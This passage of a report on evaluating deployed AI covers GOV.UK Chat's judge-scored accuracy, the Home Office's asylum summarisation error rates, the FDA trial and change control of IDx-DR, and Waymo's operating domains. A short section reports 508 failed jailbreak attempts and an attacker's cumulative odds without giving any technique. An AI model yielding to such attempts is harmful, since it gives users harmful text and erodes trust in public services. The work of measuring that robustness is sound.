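Suppose 85% of answers are accurate and the judge accepts 97% of those, but also accepts half of the inaccurate ones. Measured accuracy is then 0.97 × 0.85 + 0.50 × 0.15, or about 90%, which is five points too high. A judge might well miss half the errors if they are mostly omissions, because a fluent answer gives little sign that a condition is missing.

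Experts can correct the score by checking random samples of the judge's verdicts. If they find that 8% of 200 accepted answers are wrong and 25% of 100 rejected answers are right, the corrected accuracy is

0.90 × 0.92 + 0.10 × 0.25 = 85.3%

with an interval of about 3.5 points either way. The team should repeat this correction whenever it changes either model, since a new answering model may make mistakes that the judge is worse at spotting.

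The Government Digital Service combines its judge with expert analysis of conversation logs, so it has the data for such a correction. It does not report how often the judge and the experts agree, or how often two experts agree with each other. The experts compare answers with published GOV.UK content, so they pass an answer that repeats outdated guidance.

### What 508 failed jailbreaks show

During the two pilots, the Government Digital Service recorded 508 attempts to "jailbreak" the system (trick it into giving an inappropriate or harmful response), and all of them failed. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is 3/508, or about 0.6%.

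The bound applies only to attempts like those 508. Most of them probably came from curious members of the public, many of whom may have tried the same few well-known tricks. The two pilots also tested different versions of the system.

Just before the web pilot, the Government Digital Service acknowledged in *GOV.UK Chat* (2024) that jailbreaks had worked in earlier internal testing and remained possible. It strengthened the safeguards after those tests and worked with specialists, including the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute).

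Even if the attack success rate were within the bound, the system would have little protection against a persistent attacker. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, someone who made 500 attempts would have a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. An acceptance criterion for attacks should therefore specify the attacker's skill, the number of attempts and what the attacker is trying to obtain.

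For this tool, though, a jailbreak is probably less dangerous than an ordinary mistake. The person who sees the harmful text is usually the one who worked to produce it, so the main damage is to the government's reputation. But a parent who asks an ordinary question and gets the wrong childcare rule has no reason to doubt the answer.

### GOV.UK Chat after launch

The tool was released in the GOV.UK app on 26 March 2026 without publicity. By the official launch on 14 May, more than 7,800 people had asked over 15,000 questions, and the tool had performed as well as in the recent pilot, according to the Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). A quiet launch limits how many people a fault affects and gives the team a more natural mix of users. Users during this period averaged about two questions each, compared with four in the app pilot, whose participants had joined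 through Apple's system for testing unreleased apps.

The agency has not published an error count since launch. If the pilot's rates held and nearly all the questions were in scope, about 1,300 of the first 15,000 questions would have received an answer below the full standard. No report of a specific harmful answer seems to have appeared by early December 2026, but that is weak evidence of safety, because a person who is wrongly told they can't claim a benefit may simply not claim it.

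Automated monitoring flags possible problems for people to review. As with Amsterdam's unflagged applications, the errors it misses go uncounted unless someone also checks a random sample.

### Summarising asylum interviews

At the Home Office, which decides asylum claims, the Asylum Case Summarisation tool produces text for officials instead of the public. It uses a language model to turn an interview transcript, which can be 50 pages or longer, into a short document that helps a caseworker get to know a case or return to it later. According to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), caseworkers can't use the tool by itself to make a decision.

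A missing detail could still affect the outcome. Suppose a claimant describes two arrests and the summary omits the second, which is the one that shows the police were looking for her personally. A caseworker who relies on the summary may then underestimate the risk of sending her home.

The Home Office ran the pilot in two decision-making units over two eight-week periods, in May–June and September–October 2024. In the first period, 60 caseworkers used the tool and 15 did not. In the second, 45 used it and 15 did not. Staff logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without it.

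Technical specialists checked every summary before a caseworker could use it. They removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete, and those cases went ahead in the usual way. Caseworkers with the tool reviewed transcripts 23 minutes (32%) faster on average. A check of some decisions found similar quality with and without the tool.

The time saving is plausible but uncertain, because the data were self-reported and the Home Office picked the two units for their availability. The Home Office reported that 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries. If that figure came from the survey of 26 people after the first period, it means six caseworkers. Some interviewees said they saved little time because the summaries did not show where in the transcript each point came from. The designers had left out these references to keep the pilot simple. This also made errors harder to catch, since a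 caseworker who doubted a sentence had to search the transcript for its source.

The finding on decision quality has a more basic limit, because the specialists removed the faulty summaries first and so became part of the system that the pilot tested. The results cover only caseworkers who receive expert-approved summaries, so they don't show what happens when caseworkers also receive the faulty 9%.

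The Home Office interviewed caseworkers to learn about over-reliance, and none felt that the summary had influenced their decisions. But people are poor judges of such influence. A rehearsal with errors planted in some summaries would have been a stronger test.

### The checks that came with the rollout

The evaluation recommended fixing the tool's limitations before a full rollout, monitoring it continuously in the early stages, and evaluating it again after deployment. In *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament, the Home Office minister Alex Norris (2026) said that the tool had become operational on 27 April and that caseworkers must read all the evidence before deciding a claim. He said the arrangements for ongoing evaluation and feedback were still "being set out". In the UK testing framework's terms, the tool had reached deployment before the team had finished planning how to monitor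 it.

In another written answer a week earlier, Norris had given the tool's error rate as 9%, a figure from the pilot, which was by then about 18 months old. Norris also said that the Cabinet Office's Evaluation Taskforce had agreed the evaluation methods.

The first figures from live use came from outside government. The Open Rights Group, a digital rights organisation that campaigns for a ban on AI in immigration decisions, spent six months collecting information through MPs' questions, ministers' letters and freedom of information requests. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, which the group published in October 2026, says the tool uses OpenAI's GPT-4o and that error rates were higher in live samples than in the pilot.

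Home Office experts checked 203 summaries between April and July, and 22% failed an initial assessment, according to the Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*. At a second stage, 30 of 56 summaries failed. The Open Rights Group counts those 30 as 15% of all 203.

*The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) gives more detail from the released files. At the first stage, 139 summaries passed and 45 failed, which leaves 19 with neither result. A summary failed if the expert judged it not useful or scored it 2 or less for consistency. Experts also scored relevance, but a summary could not fail because of a low relevance score.

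### Did the error rate really rise?

Both live failure rates are above the pilot's 9%, but only the higher one is strong evidence of a rise. The 95% Wilson interval is 17% to 28% for 45 failures in 203 (22%), and 11% to 20% for 30 in 203 (15%). The Home Office does not say how many summaries the specialists checked in the pilot. If the 334 logged cases were those that passed, the total was about 367, and the interval for the pilot's 9% is roughly 6% to 12%. Chance would then be a very unlikely explanation for a rise to 22%, but the evidence for a rise to 15% would be borderline.

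The better figure depends on how the experts chose the 56 summaries for the second stage. If they re-examined only doubtful summaries, 15% might be a reasonable estimate of confirmed failures. If they chose the 56 from summaries that had passed, the true rate would be much higher than either figure. The Electronic Immigration Network notes that the Open Rights Group could not establish exactly how the experts tested for a fail.

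The pilot's specialists also rejected summaries for being inaccurate or incomplete, whereas in live use a summary could fail for not being useful. The live experts may have counted more kinds of fault, or they may have passed summaries that the pilot's specialists would have rejected. One group could settle this with fairly little work by applying both rules to the same summaries.

Whether or not the rate rose, it is high for a tool that no longer has a specialist checking every output. The Open Rights Group's best-known figure, that experts checked only 0.3% of summaries, is a less serious criticism than it sounds, mainly because the precision of a random sample depends almost entirely on the number checked. A sample of 203 gives nearly the same interval for 70,000 summaries as for 7,000. The figure also rests on an estimate of 70,000 cases, which may be too high, since the tool started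 at the end of April.

Checking a sample of summaries measures errors but doesn't remove them. In the pilot, specialists stopped faulty summaries from reaching caseworkers, but in live use at least 99% of summaries may have gone out without that check. If a failure rate of 15% to 22% applied to 70,000 summaries, between 10,000 and 16,000 would have been unfit for use. According to Illingworth, staff sent seven reports to the feedback inbox in four months, so the Home Office can't rely on caseworkers to report most of the failures.

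### The Home Office's reply

The Home Office defended the tools in a statement to WIRED, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). It said that trained caseworkers make the decisions and use AI only to help them navigate interview records and policy information. It also said that it regularly monitors the tools' performance and has committed to publishing updated evaluations.

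If caseworkers read the whole transcript, many faulty summaries will be harmless, but the 23-minute time saving raises some doubt about whether they do. The summary could save that time by helping caseworkers navigate a transcript they still read in full, or by leading them to skim it. The pilot did not separate the two. Illingworth describes the summary as what the decision maker actually reads, but neither he nor the Home Office has published a measurement of how people use it.

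An independent inspection also found that the wider system for checking decisions was weak. *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026) reported that the main decision-making units had missed their quality targets for over two years. These targets required at least 75% of interviews and decisions to reach one of the top two quality scores. Tuckett, the independent chief inspector of borders and immigration, found that managers had concentrated on productivity, and that quality assurance was limited and lacked feedback loops. The inspection ended before the summarisation tool was rolled out, so it does not show that the tool made decisions worse. Its findings do indicate that the caseworker is a less dependable safeguard than the Home Office suggests in its reply.

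Checks also stopped on a companion tool that searches and summarises policy on claimants' home countries. Norris said in April that expert testing was continuing, but by August his colleague Anna Turley had confirmed that it had ended, according to the Electronic Immigration Network.

### How many summaries would be enough?

Suppose the Home Office treats 9% as the highest acceptable error rate and wants to know if the live rate has reached 12%. It first has to choose how often it will accept a wrong conclusion. A common choice is a 5% chance of a false alarm if the rate is 9%, and an 80% chance of detecting the increase if the rate is 12%.

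On a normal distribution, these choices correspond to 1.645 and 0.842 standard errors. The sample has to be large enough for both margins to fit into the gap between 9% and 12%:

n = ((1.645 × √(0.09 × 0.91) + 0.842 × √(0.12 × 0.88)) / (0.12 − 0.09))²

That comes to about 616 randomly selected summaries. The Home Office would expect about 55 errors at the old rate and 74 at the new one, and would flag an increase at 68.

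With 203 summaries, the equivalent rule would detect a rise to 12% only about four times in ten. The live sample was therefore big enough to reveal a jump to 22% but too small to detect a smaller rise reliably. At the pace of April to July, collecting 616 checks would take about a year, and a fault could go undetected for that long.

The calculation treats 9% as a fixed limit. Showing that the rate has risen since the pilot is harder, because the pilot's 9% is itself an estimate. If it came from about 367 summaries, the chance of detecting a three-point rise would be only about 64%, even if the live rate were measured perfectly. Setting a fixed limit in advance avoids this problem.

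The checks seem to take little time compared with what the tool saves. The 23 minutes saved per transcript is 32% of the review time, so a review without the tool takes about 72 minutes. If each check took that long, 616 checks would take about 740 hours, which is less than 3% of the nearly 27,000 hours freed by saving 23 minutes on each of 70,000 cases.

An overall sample can still miss a problem in one group. The Home Office would need about 616 summaries from claimants of a particular nationality to detect the same rise in that group. The pilot was too small to test for differences across all characteristics, and the Home Office recommended monitoring for them after rollout.

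### Testing effort and potential harm

| | GOV.UK Chat | Asylum Case Summarisation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who reads the output | The person asking | A caseworker deciding someone else's claim |
| What an error could lead to | A missed benefit, a late tax return | A wrongly refused claim, return to danger |
| Who can notice the error | The user, by following links to the guidance | The caseworker, by reading the transcript |
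| Size of pilots | 10,777 users, 26,508 questions | 334 logged cases with the tool, 95 without |
| Release | App users first, without publicity | All asylum caseworkers, from April 2026 |
| Known checks in live use | Automated monitoring, with people reviewing flagged problems | Experts checked 203 summaries in the first months |

Under the UK framework, testing should be proportionate to risk, so the summarisation tool should have had the more demanding tests. Before rollout it did in one respect, since specialists read every summary while the GOV.UK team scored a sample of answers. After rollout, the GOV.UK tool had the more demanding tests. The Home Office dropped its strongest safeguard just as the number of cases grew from hundreds to tens of thousands, and the monitoring that could have justified dropping it was not ready on the first day.

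GOV.UK Chat has a larger audience, which partly justifies its larger pilots, because a small error rate across millions of users could do a lot of damage in total. But its users can see the answer and compare it with the guidance. The Open Rights Group found that nobody tells asylum claimants when AI has summarised their interview, so the person most likely to notice a missing arrest has no chance to point it out. Letting claimants or their lawyers correct the summary would add a check by someone who knows the facts, although it would take time and would help people without legal advice less.

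A change of model may soon require new tests. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI told WIRED that it would retire GPT-4 in January 2027. WIRED describes the asylum tools as built on GPT-4, but the Open Rights Group names the later GPT-4o, so the retirement may not affect them. When the Home Office does replace the model, neither the 9% from the pilot nor the results from the live sample will apply to the new version. The 203 summaries that experts have marked, and their transcripts, could form the start of a regression test for it.

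## An AI diagnostic device: the trial before approval and the control of later changes

The Home Office could put its summarisation tool into use without a regulator's approval, and it can replace the model inside without approval too. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a diagnostic program can go on sale, and a significant change to the program normally needs a new application. In April 2018, IDx-DR, which looks for diabetic eye disease, became the first AI system in any field of medicine that the FDA authorised to give a diagnosis without a clinician also reading the image. The maker later renamed it LumineticsCore, according to *Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI*.

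### Intended use

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, a condition called diabetic retinopathy. Doctors can treat it best if they find it early, but fewer than half of patients with diabetes have eye examinations as often as recommended. IDx-DR moves the examination to the primary care office, where patients already go.

Office staff photograph each eye twice with a specific camera, the Topcon NW400. The software sends the four images to the company's server, which checks their quality and then looks for "more than mild" retinopathy, a category that includes swelling at the centre of the retina. Patients with a positive result go to an eye specialist, and those with a negative result are screened again later. If the images are too poor for either result, the staff must try again or refer the patient. The FDA's decision summary, which Innolitics' *IDx-DR* reproduces, limits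 the device to adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy.

These limits matter because the same software can carry a different risk in other patients. The FDA tolerates some missed cases partly because retinopathy usually progresses slowly, so the next screening gives another chance to find it. In pregnancy, it can progress very rapidly. The FDA therefore told doctors not to use IDx-DR on pregnant patients, according to a reprint of its announcement in Drug Discovery and Development. Even if the device detected disease equally well in pregnancy, a missed case would be more likely to lead to vision loss.

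People who already have a diagnosis need to know whether their disease has become worse, and an output of "detected" wouldn't show that.

The maker paired an improved version of the system with a cheaper handheld camera, which changed the input to one image per eye, with less contrast and a smaller area of retina. The company ran another study in eight primary care clinics in 2023, with advice from the FDA on its design, as *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes.

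### From a hazard to a residual risk

Device makers generally manage such risks under ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices. Its central idea is that a fault causes harm only through a chain of events that connects it to a person. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a wrong test result. If a sequence of events exposes someone to the hazard, this creates a hazardous situation, which may or may not end in harm.

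The standard therefore allows the maker to split the probability of harm in two:

probability of harm = P₁ × P₂

P₁ is the chance that the hazardous situation arises, and P₂ is the chance that it then leads to harm. A diagnostic trial can estimate P₁ for a missed case fairly well, but it gives almost no information about P₂, which depends on how fast the disease progresses and when the patient next sees a doctor.

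The maker then chooses controls in a fixed order of preference: a safer design, protective measures built into the device, then warnings and training. The maker checks that each control is in place and works, and looks for new risks it creates. ISO 14971 sets no universal limit for the risk that remains, called the residual risk, so the maker has to define in advance what is acceptable. For IDx-DR, the FDA then compared the benefits and risks itself.

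The FDA's summary lists risks and controls but not the steps between them. Filled in for illustration, two entries in the device's risk register could look like this:

| | Missed disease | Ungradable images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hazard | A false "not detected" result | No result |
| Sequence of events | The software overlooks early damage, and the office tells the patient to return next year | A cataract blurs the images, repeated attempts fail, and the office forgets to refer the patient |
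| Hazardous situation | A patient with disease goes without specialist care | A patient who may have disease goes unexamined |
| Harm | Late treatment, lost vision | Late treatment, lost vision |
| Controls | Detectors for specific kinds of damage; advice to repeat the screening | Immediate feedback on image quality; eye drops that widen the pupil; staff training; instruction to refer |
| Check of the controls | Sensitivity in a clinical trial | Share of patients from whom newly trained staff get usable images, with a minimum of 80% |
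| Residual risk | 25 of 198 diseased patients missed in the trial | 33 of 852 patients without a result, 10 of them diseased |

A working register would also include a severity rating and a named owner for each harm. The last control in the second column is the weakest, because it depends on busy office staff remembering to act, and the trial did not test whether they would.

### The trial of 2017

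*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes a trial that enrolled 900 people at ten primary care sites between January and July 2017. A pivotal trial is the main study on which a regulator bases its decision. The device's maker, IDx, paid for the trial, and the company's founder was the paper's lead author. To protect the result, an outside firm locked the software before the trial and denied the company access to the images and outputs until the data were final.

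The staff who took the photographs had never photographed an eye before and received four hours of training. The trial was therefore a full validation, because it tested the camera, the training and the staff as well as the algorithm.

To create the reference standard, which served as the test oracle, certified photographers took three-dimensional images of the same eyes with another camera. These images were better than the ones IDx-DR used and covered more than twice as much of the retina. Three readers at a specialist centre in Wisconsin graded them by majority vote, without seeing the device's output.

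Even this oracle missed some cases. A separate type of scan, which measures retinal thickness, showed swelling at the centre of the retina in 19 patients. The readers had identified only six of them from photographs, while IDx-DR gave 16 of them a positive result. Counting the scan findings as disease too gave the device a sensitivity of 85.9%, slightly below the main figure.

Too few patients with disease enrolled at first, so the organisers began to recruit people with poorly controlled blood sugar. Among the 500 fully analysed patients recruited in the ordinary way, 97 (19%) had more than mild retinopathy, compared with 32% of the other 319. The researchers adjusted the specificity for this.

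| Measure | Rate the trial had to rule out | Rate assumed in planning | Result | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitivity | 75% | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% |
| Specificity | 77.5% | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% |
| Patients with usable images | – | – | 96.1% | 94.6% to 97.3% |

In earlier studies that Abràmoff and colleagues cite, ophthalmologists detected between 33% and 73% of cases against the same grading scale, a lower sensitivity than IDx-DR's. IDx-DR also detected 37 of the 38 patients whose disease threatened their sight, including all 16 with the most advanced form. With only 16 such patients, though, a device that misses up to 17% of them could plausibly have detected them all.

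### What were 85% and 82.5% tested against?

Abràmoff and colleagues report that sensitivity exceeded an endpoint of 85%. The confidence interval starts at 81.8%, so the trial did not establish that the true sensitivity is above 85%, but it was not required to.

In the formal test, the researchers had to reject the null hypothesis that the device finds fewer than 75% of diseased patients. They could reject it if the lower end of the interval was above 75%, and it was 81.8%. The 85% was the alternative hypothesis, the performance that the planners assumed when they calculated how many patients they needed.

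The planned sample size fits this reading. The plan called for at least 149 diseased patients. With that many, a simple version of the test passes if measured sensitivity is above

0.75 + 1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25/149) = 0.82

A device with a true sensitivity of 85% would reach this about 85% of the time, the chance of success the researchers say they planned for.

The trial had 198 diseased patients, and the device missed 25 of them. By the Wilson interval, it could have missed up to 37 and still ruled out a sensitivity of 75% or lower. To rule out 85% or lower, it could have missed no more than 19. The specificity result is stronger because its whole interval lies above both 77.5% and 82.5%.

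In its summary, the FDA calls 85% and 82.5% "performance thresholds" and does not mention the null hypotheses, so someone who reads only the summary could easily overestimate what the trial proved. For example, a device with a true sensitivity of 80%, which misses one diseased patient in five, would have had roughly a one-in-three chance of passing the formal test with 198 cases.

### Patients who dropped out of the figures

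Of the 892 people who completed the trial, 73 do not appear in the main results. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute 40 of these to missing grades from the reading centre and 33 to images the device could not use. The FDA's summary gives the same figures in one place and 35 and 38 in another, without explaining the difference.

The researchers reran the analysis assuming the device was wrong about all 40 ungraded patients. Sensitivity fell to 80.7%, and the lower end of its interval was 76.7%, so the device would still have passed. This is a good way to handle missing data because the conclusion doesn't depend on a guess about who was missing.

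Ten of the 33 patients with unusable images had more than mild retinopathy. If doctors' offices had referred all these patients, as the label instructs, the whole procedure would have caught 183 of 208 diseased patients (88%), compared with 173 (83%) if they had referred none. Referral, a step outside the software, can therefore change the result by five percentage points.

Nearly half of the 73 had cataracts or lenses that the graders could not assess, compared with a tenth of the patients in the main analysis. Abràmoff and colleagues report no significant difference by race, but their table shows that 34 of 265 Black participants (13%) had no analysable result, compared with 39 of 627 others (6%). In a simple two-group comparison, chance would produce a gap that large only about once in a thousand trials. Picking out one comparison after seeing the numbers exaggerates its significance,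 and the published table does not separate the device's failures from the reading centre's. The gap still deserved a follow-up, because equal accuracy across groups does not help patients who get no result.

### Will the next screening catch a missed case?

The FDA justifies accepting some missed disease by relying on repeat screening. If the results of each screening were independent, a diseased patient with a 12.6% chance of being missed at one screening would have a 1.6% chance of being missed at two.

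A smaller study in the same application suggests that the screenings are far from independent. Three operators photographed 24 people ten times each, using two cameras. For 23 of the 24, the device gave the same output every time. This consistency is useful in a clinic, but it also means that the device would probably repeat a mistake. If it misses damage that lies outside the photographed area, another photograph of the same area won't help. Repeat screening would then work mainly because the disease progresses until the device can detect it, by which time some damage may be permanent.

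### Results in other clinics

An almost identical version of the software had earlier reached a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory set of images. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute most of the ten-point drop to the trial's better reference images, less experienced photographers and less selective group of patients. A developer who had stopped at the laboratory test would have expected the software to miss about 3% of diseased patients instead of 13%.

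Studies in Dutch diabetes care, which used European versions of IDx-DR, gave mixed results. *Diagnostic Accuracy of a Device for the Automated Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy in a Primary Care Setting* (Verbraak and colleagues, 2019) reported a sensitivity of 79.4% for more than mild retinopathy and a specificity of 93.8%. Because few patients had the disease, the confidence interval for sensitivity was wide, from about 67% to 88%, so the result is compatible with the American one.

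Van der Heijden and colleagues, in *Validation of automated screening for referable diabetic retinopathy with the IDx-DR device* (2018), compared the device with specialists who graded the same patients on two scales. The device's outputs were the same in both comparisons, but its sensitivity was 91% on one scale and 68% on the other because the scales define disease differently. An acceptance criterion for sensitivity therefore has to name the grading scale. Only 898 of 1,415 patients had images good enough for both the experts and the device, so a claim of 96% usable images holds only for clinics that photograph patients the way the trial did.

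The device is meant to get more people examined, and these accuracy figures don't show whether it does. Wolf and colleagues tested this in *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (2024), randomly assigning 164 young people with diabetes to an AI examination during a clinic visit or to an ordinary referral. Within six months, everyone in the AI group had completed an eye examination, compared with 22% of the referral group. The participants were 8 to 21 years old, younger than those in the 2017 trial, so the study is stronger evidence for screening at the clinic than for the device's accuracy in children.

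### Changing the device after authorisation

A trial tests one version of a device. The 2018 authorisation already included a protocol that defined how large a change to the device's specifications would require a new submission. Digital Diagnostics, as the company is now called, obtained clearance for later versions in 2021 and 2022. The 510k Database, an independent site that compiles FDA records, lists review times of 181 and 269 days and no authorised plan for future changes to either version.

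Waiting that long for every improvement has a cost, because patients keep using the worse version in the meantime. In 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve changes ahead of time through a predetermined change control plan. The maker submits the plan along with the device. Once the FDA has authorised both, the maker can make the listed changes without a new application, provided that it follows the plan. The FDA's final guidance on AI devices dates from December 2024, with a replacement in August 2025, and describes three parts:

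- a description of the planned changes and the performance they should achieve
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing each change, with acceptance criteria
- an impact assessment, which sets out the benefits and risks of the changes and how the tests address those risks

The FDA's August 2025 version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, keeps this structure. The guidance applies to the FDA's main routes to market (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

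The December text, transcribed in Innolitics' *2024 FDA Guidance* (2024), allows for both manual retraining and software that updates itself. It recommends test data independent of the training and tuning data, generally from several other sites. It also recommends that the label tell users that the device can change and summarise the current version's performance.

Such guidance is not binding, but makers must follow an authorised plan. If a retrained model fails the plan's criteria and the maker releases it anyway, the FDA can treat the device as illegal to sell and seize it. The December text also guards against small losses adding up over successive versions, as they could with GOV.UK Chat. A maker that applies for clearance by comparing a new device with an older one that has a plan must use the older device as it was before any changes under that plan.

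### A worked example: retraining to miss fewer cases

Suppose the maker of a device like IDx-DR wants to retrain its diagnostic algorithm on more images from the same camera. The description of changes covers only this retraining. The patients, camera, image-quality check and possible outputs stay the same, so a version for pregnant patients would still need a new application.

The protocol specifies a test set of 600 patients with more than mild retinopathy and 1,200 without, from 12 clinics that supplied no images for training or tuning. A reading centre grades all of them. The retrained version must meet three criteria:

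| Criterion | Pass rule | What it allows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitivity | Lower end of the 95% Wilson interval at least 85% | At most 72 missed cases |
| Specificity | Lower end of the 95% Wilson interval at least 87% | At most 133 false alarms |
| Change in sensitivity from the authorised version | Lower end of the 95% interval above −2 percentage points | A small loss at most |

On this test set, the authorised version detects 524 of the 600 cases, and the retrained version detects 540 with 118 false alarms. The retrained version meets the first two criteria. The authorised version would fail the first because it is much harder to show that sensitivity is above 85% than above 75%. Its sensitivity is about the same as that of IDx-DR in its trial.

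The third criterion compares two versions on the same patients, so only the patients on whom they disagree matter. Let b be the number of cases that only the new version finds, and c the number that only the old one finds. The change in sensitivity is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

If b is 30 and c is 14, the change is +2.7 percentage points, with an interval from +0.5 to +4.8. The retrained version then passes, so the maker can release it, update the label and record the change without waiting for the FDA.

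The impact assessment should still address the 14 patients whom the retraining made worse off. If they are spread across patient groups, they are probably a normal side effect of an improvement. If ten of them have cataracts, the new version has shifted a risk onto one group, and it would pass a protocol that has no criterion for that group.

A protocol also needs to limit the number of attempts. A version whose true sensitivity is exactly 85% has about a 2.5% chance of meeting the first criterion. If the maker tried ten such versions, each on a new test set, the chance that at least one would pass would be about 22%. Reusing one test set is also a problem, because the maker gradually learns which changes suit those particular patients.

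Good test data are also expensive. At the 19% prevalence among the trial's ordinary recruits, finding 600 diseased patients means examining about 3,100 people, more than three times as many as the original trial enrolled. Archived images could reduce the cost, but only if they come from the right camera and from clinics whose data were not used in training.

### The FDA's guidance at the end of 2026

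The guidance on change plans is final, but the broader guidance on testing, documenting and monitoring AI devices throughout their lives is still a draft from January 2025. The FDA had put it on its lower-priority list for fiscal 2026. The agency moved it to the top list for fiscal 2027, which began in October, as Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*.

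Devices that use generative AI are at an earlier stage. On 18 August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on their risk assessment, evaluation before sale and monitoring afterwards. The paper drew hundreds of comments, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026), and draft guidance is among the priorities for fiscal 2027. As of June 2026, the FDA had authorised about 1,450 other AI devices but did not appear to have authorised any that use generative AI, according to *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

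### How well do makers test and monitor other devices?

IDx-DR was tested unusually thoroughly. Most AI devices reach the market by showing substantial equivalence to a device already on sale, which often takes less evidence. IDx-DR had no predecessor, so the FDA created a new class for it, and later products in that class must meet the same requirements. Rivals have run similar studies. Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*, report three prospective trials of their company's AEYE-DS, totaling more than 1,200 patients.

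The published evidence is weaker for AI medical devices as a whole. Windecker and colleagues examined the public summaries of 903 devices in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (2025). They found a clinical performance study reported for 505 devices and an explicit statement that none had been done for 218. Only 41 of the 505 had a study identified as prospective, and fewer than a third had results reported by sex. Makers may have done tests that the summaries leave out, but a hospital can't use those results to choose a product if it never sees them.

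*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) linked 60 of 950 devices to 182 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, which suggests that a fair number of faults could have been found beforehand. However, recalls are a crude measure because they include faults unrelated to AI and leave out errors that nobody notices.

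The main difficulty in monitoring a device like IDx-DR is that some errors go unnoticed. A specialist examines patients with positive results, so clinics can learn about false alarms through routine care. Patients with negative results go home, and a missed case may be discovered years later or never. Amsterdam's unflagged applications posed the same problem.

The FDA asked for public comments on measuring performance in real use in September 2025, and Congress has told it to report on whether it needs new powers to oversee such monitoring. Clinics could run a basic check without waiting for either. In the trial, 25 of the 581 patients with a negative result (4.3%) had the disease. If a group of clinics sent 400 randomly chosen patients with negative results to a specialist, they would expect to find about 17 missed cases at that rate, and could estimate the true share of negative results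 that were wrong to within about two percentage points.

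## Driverless cars: operating conditions, scenarios and release criteria

The FDA could limit IDx-DR to one camera and one group of patients. A driverless car's inputs are harder to control because they depend on what other people do. The developer can restrict the roads, speeds and weather, but still has to test how the car responds to whatever happens within those limits.

Waymo began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project and has run driverless taxis for the public since 2020. It publishes its test methods and driverless mileage. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a study summary from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), reports that other operators do not release their mileage. Without it, people outside those companies cannot calculate how often their cars crash.

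### The operational design domain

An operational design domain is the set of conditions that engineers design a driving system to handle, such as places, road types, speeds, weather and times of day. Waymo's cars are at level 4 on the industry's scale from 0 to 5, which means they do all the driving within their domain and never rely on a person to take over. The domain therefore makes up much of the system description.

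Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022), in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*, compared the domain of Waymo's first service, in the suburbs of Phoenix, with the one planned for San Francisco and central Phoenix:

| | Phoenix suburbs | San Francisco and central Phoenix |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Land use | Urban and suburban | Dense urban |
| Highest speed limit | 45 mph | 30 mph |
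| Tunnels | Yes | No |
| Roundabouts | Yes | No |
| Light rail crossings at junctions | No | Yes |

Each difference changes the tests, so the team could drop its roundabout scenarios but had to add scenarios with trams. Other differences appeared only in driving data. The new areas had eight to nine times as many pedestrians, and crowds of more than 20 people were 50 times as common in San Francisco as in the suburbs. The team therefore staged scenes in which someone breaks out of a crowd into the car's path.

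Waymo (2020) ties each decision about readiness to a domain, a use and a type of vehicle, so the domain alone doesn't identify what Waymo is testing. The software version matters too. The domain also has legal force. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approved an expanded domain for Waymo on 21 November 2025, and Waymo attached a statement and map of it to a filing with the state's utilities regulator.

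### Harm from faults and harm without a fault

ISO 26262, one of the two main standards carmakers use to look for hazards, covers faults in electrical and electronic systems, such as a steering controller that fails. Engineers combine each hazard with a driving situation and rate the result for severity, exposure (how often the situation arises) and controllability (whether the driver or others could prevent the harm). The ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level from A to D, with D requiring the strictest engineering.

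If a fault makes a car drift sideways on a city street, severity and exposure both get the top rating. If a driver could easily correct the drift, the level is B. With nobody at the wheel, controllability gets the worst rating and the level rises to D. Salem, Kirschbaum and colleagues (2024) point out in *Risk Management Core* that ISO 26262 does not specify how much risk the measures for each level remove, or how much may remain. A team can therefore follow the standard fully without knowing how safe the car is.

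ISO 21448 covers harm that occurs even when every part works as designed. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (Nolte, Brettin et al., 2025) describes two causes of such harm. The specification may be incomplete, for example if it doesn't cover a police officer waving traffic through a red light. Or the technology may not be good enough for the domain, for example if a camera can't pick out a cyclist against a low sun.

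The low sun is a triggering condition, a feature of a situation that turns a weakness in the system into hazardous behaviour. The weakness is there all day, but a test at noon won't reveal it. ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether developers know about them and whether the car handles them safely:

| | Safe | Unsafe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Known | The car stops for a pedestrian at a crossing | The car brakes late for a cyclist against a low sun |
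| Unknown | The car would handle a street parade, but nobody has tried it | The car would misread some object that nobody has thought to test |

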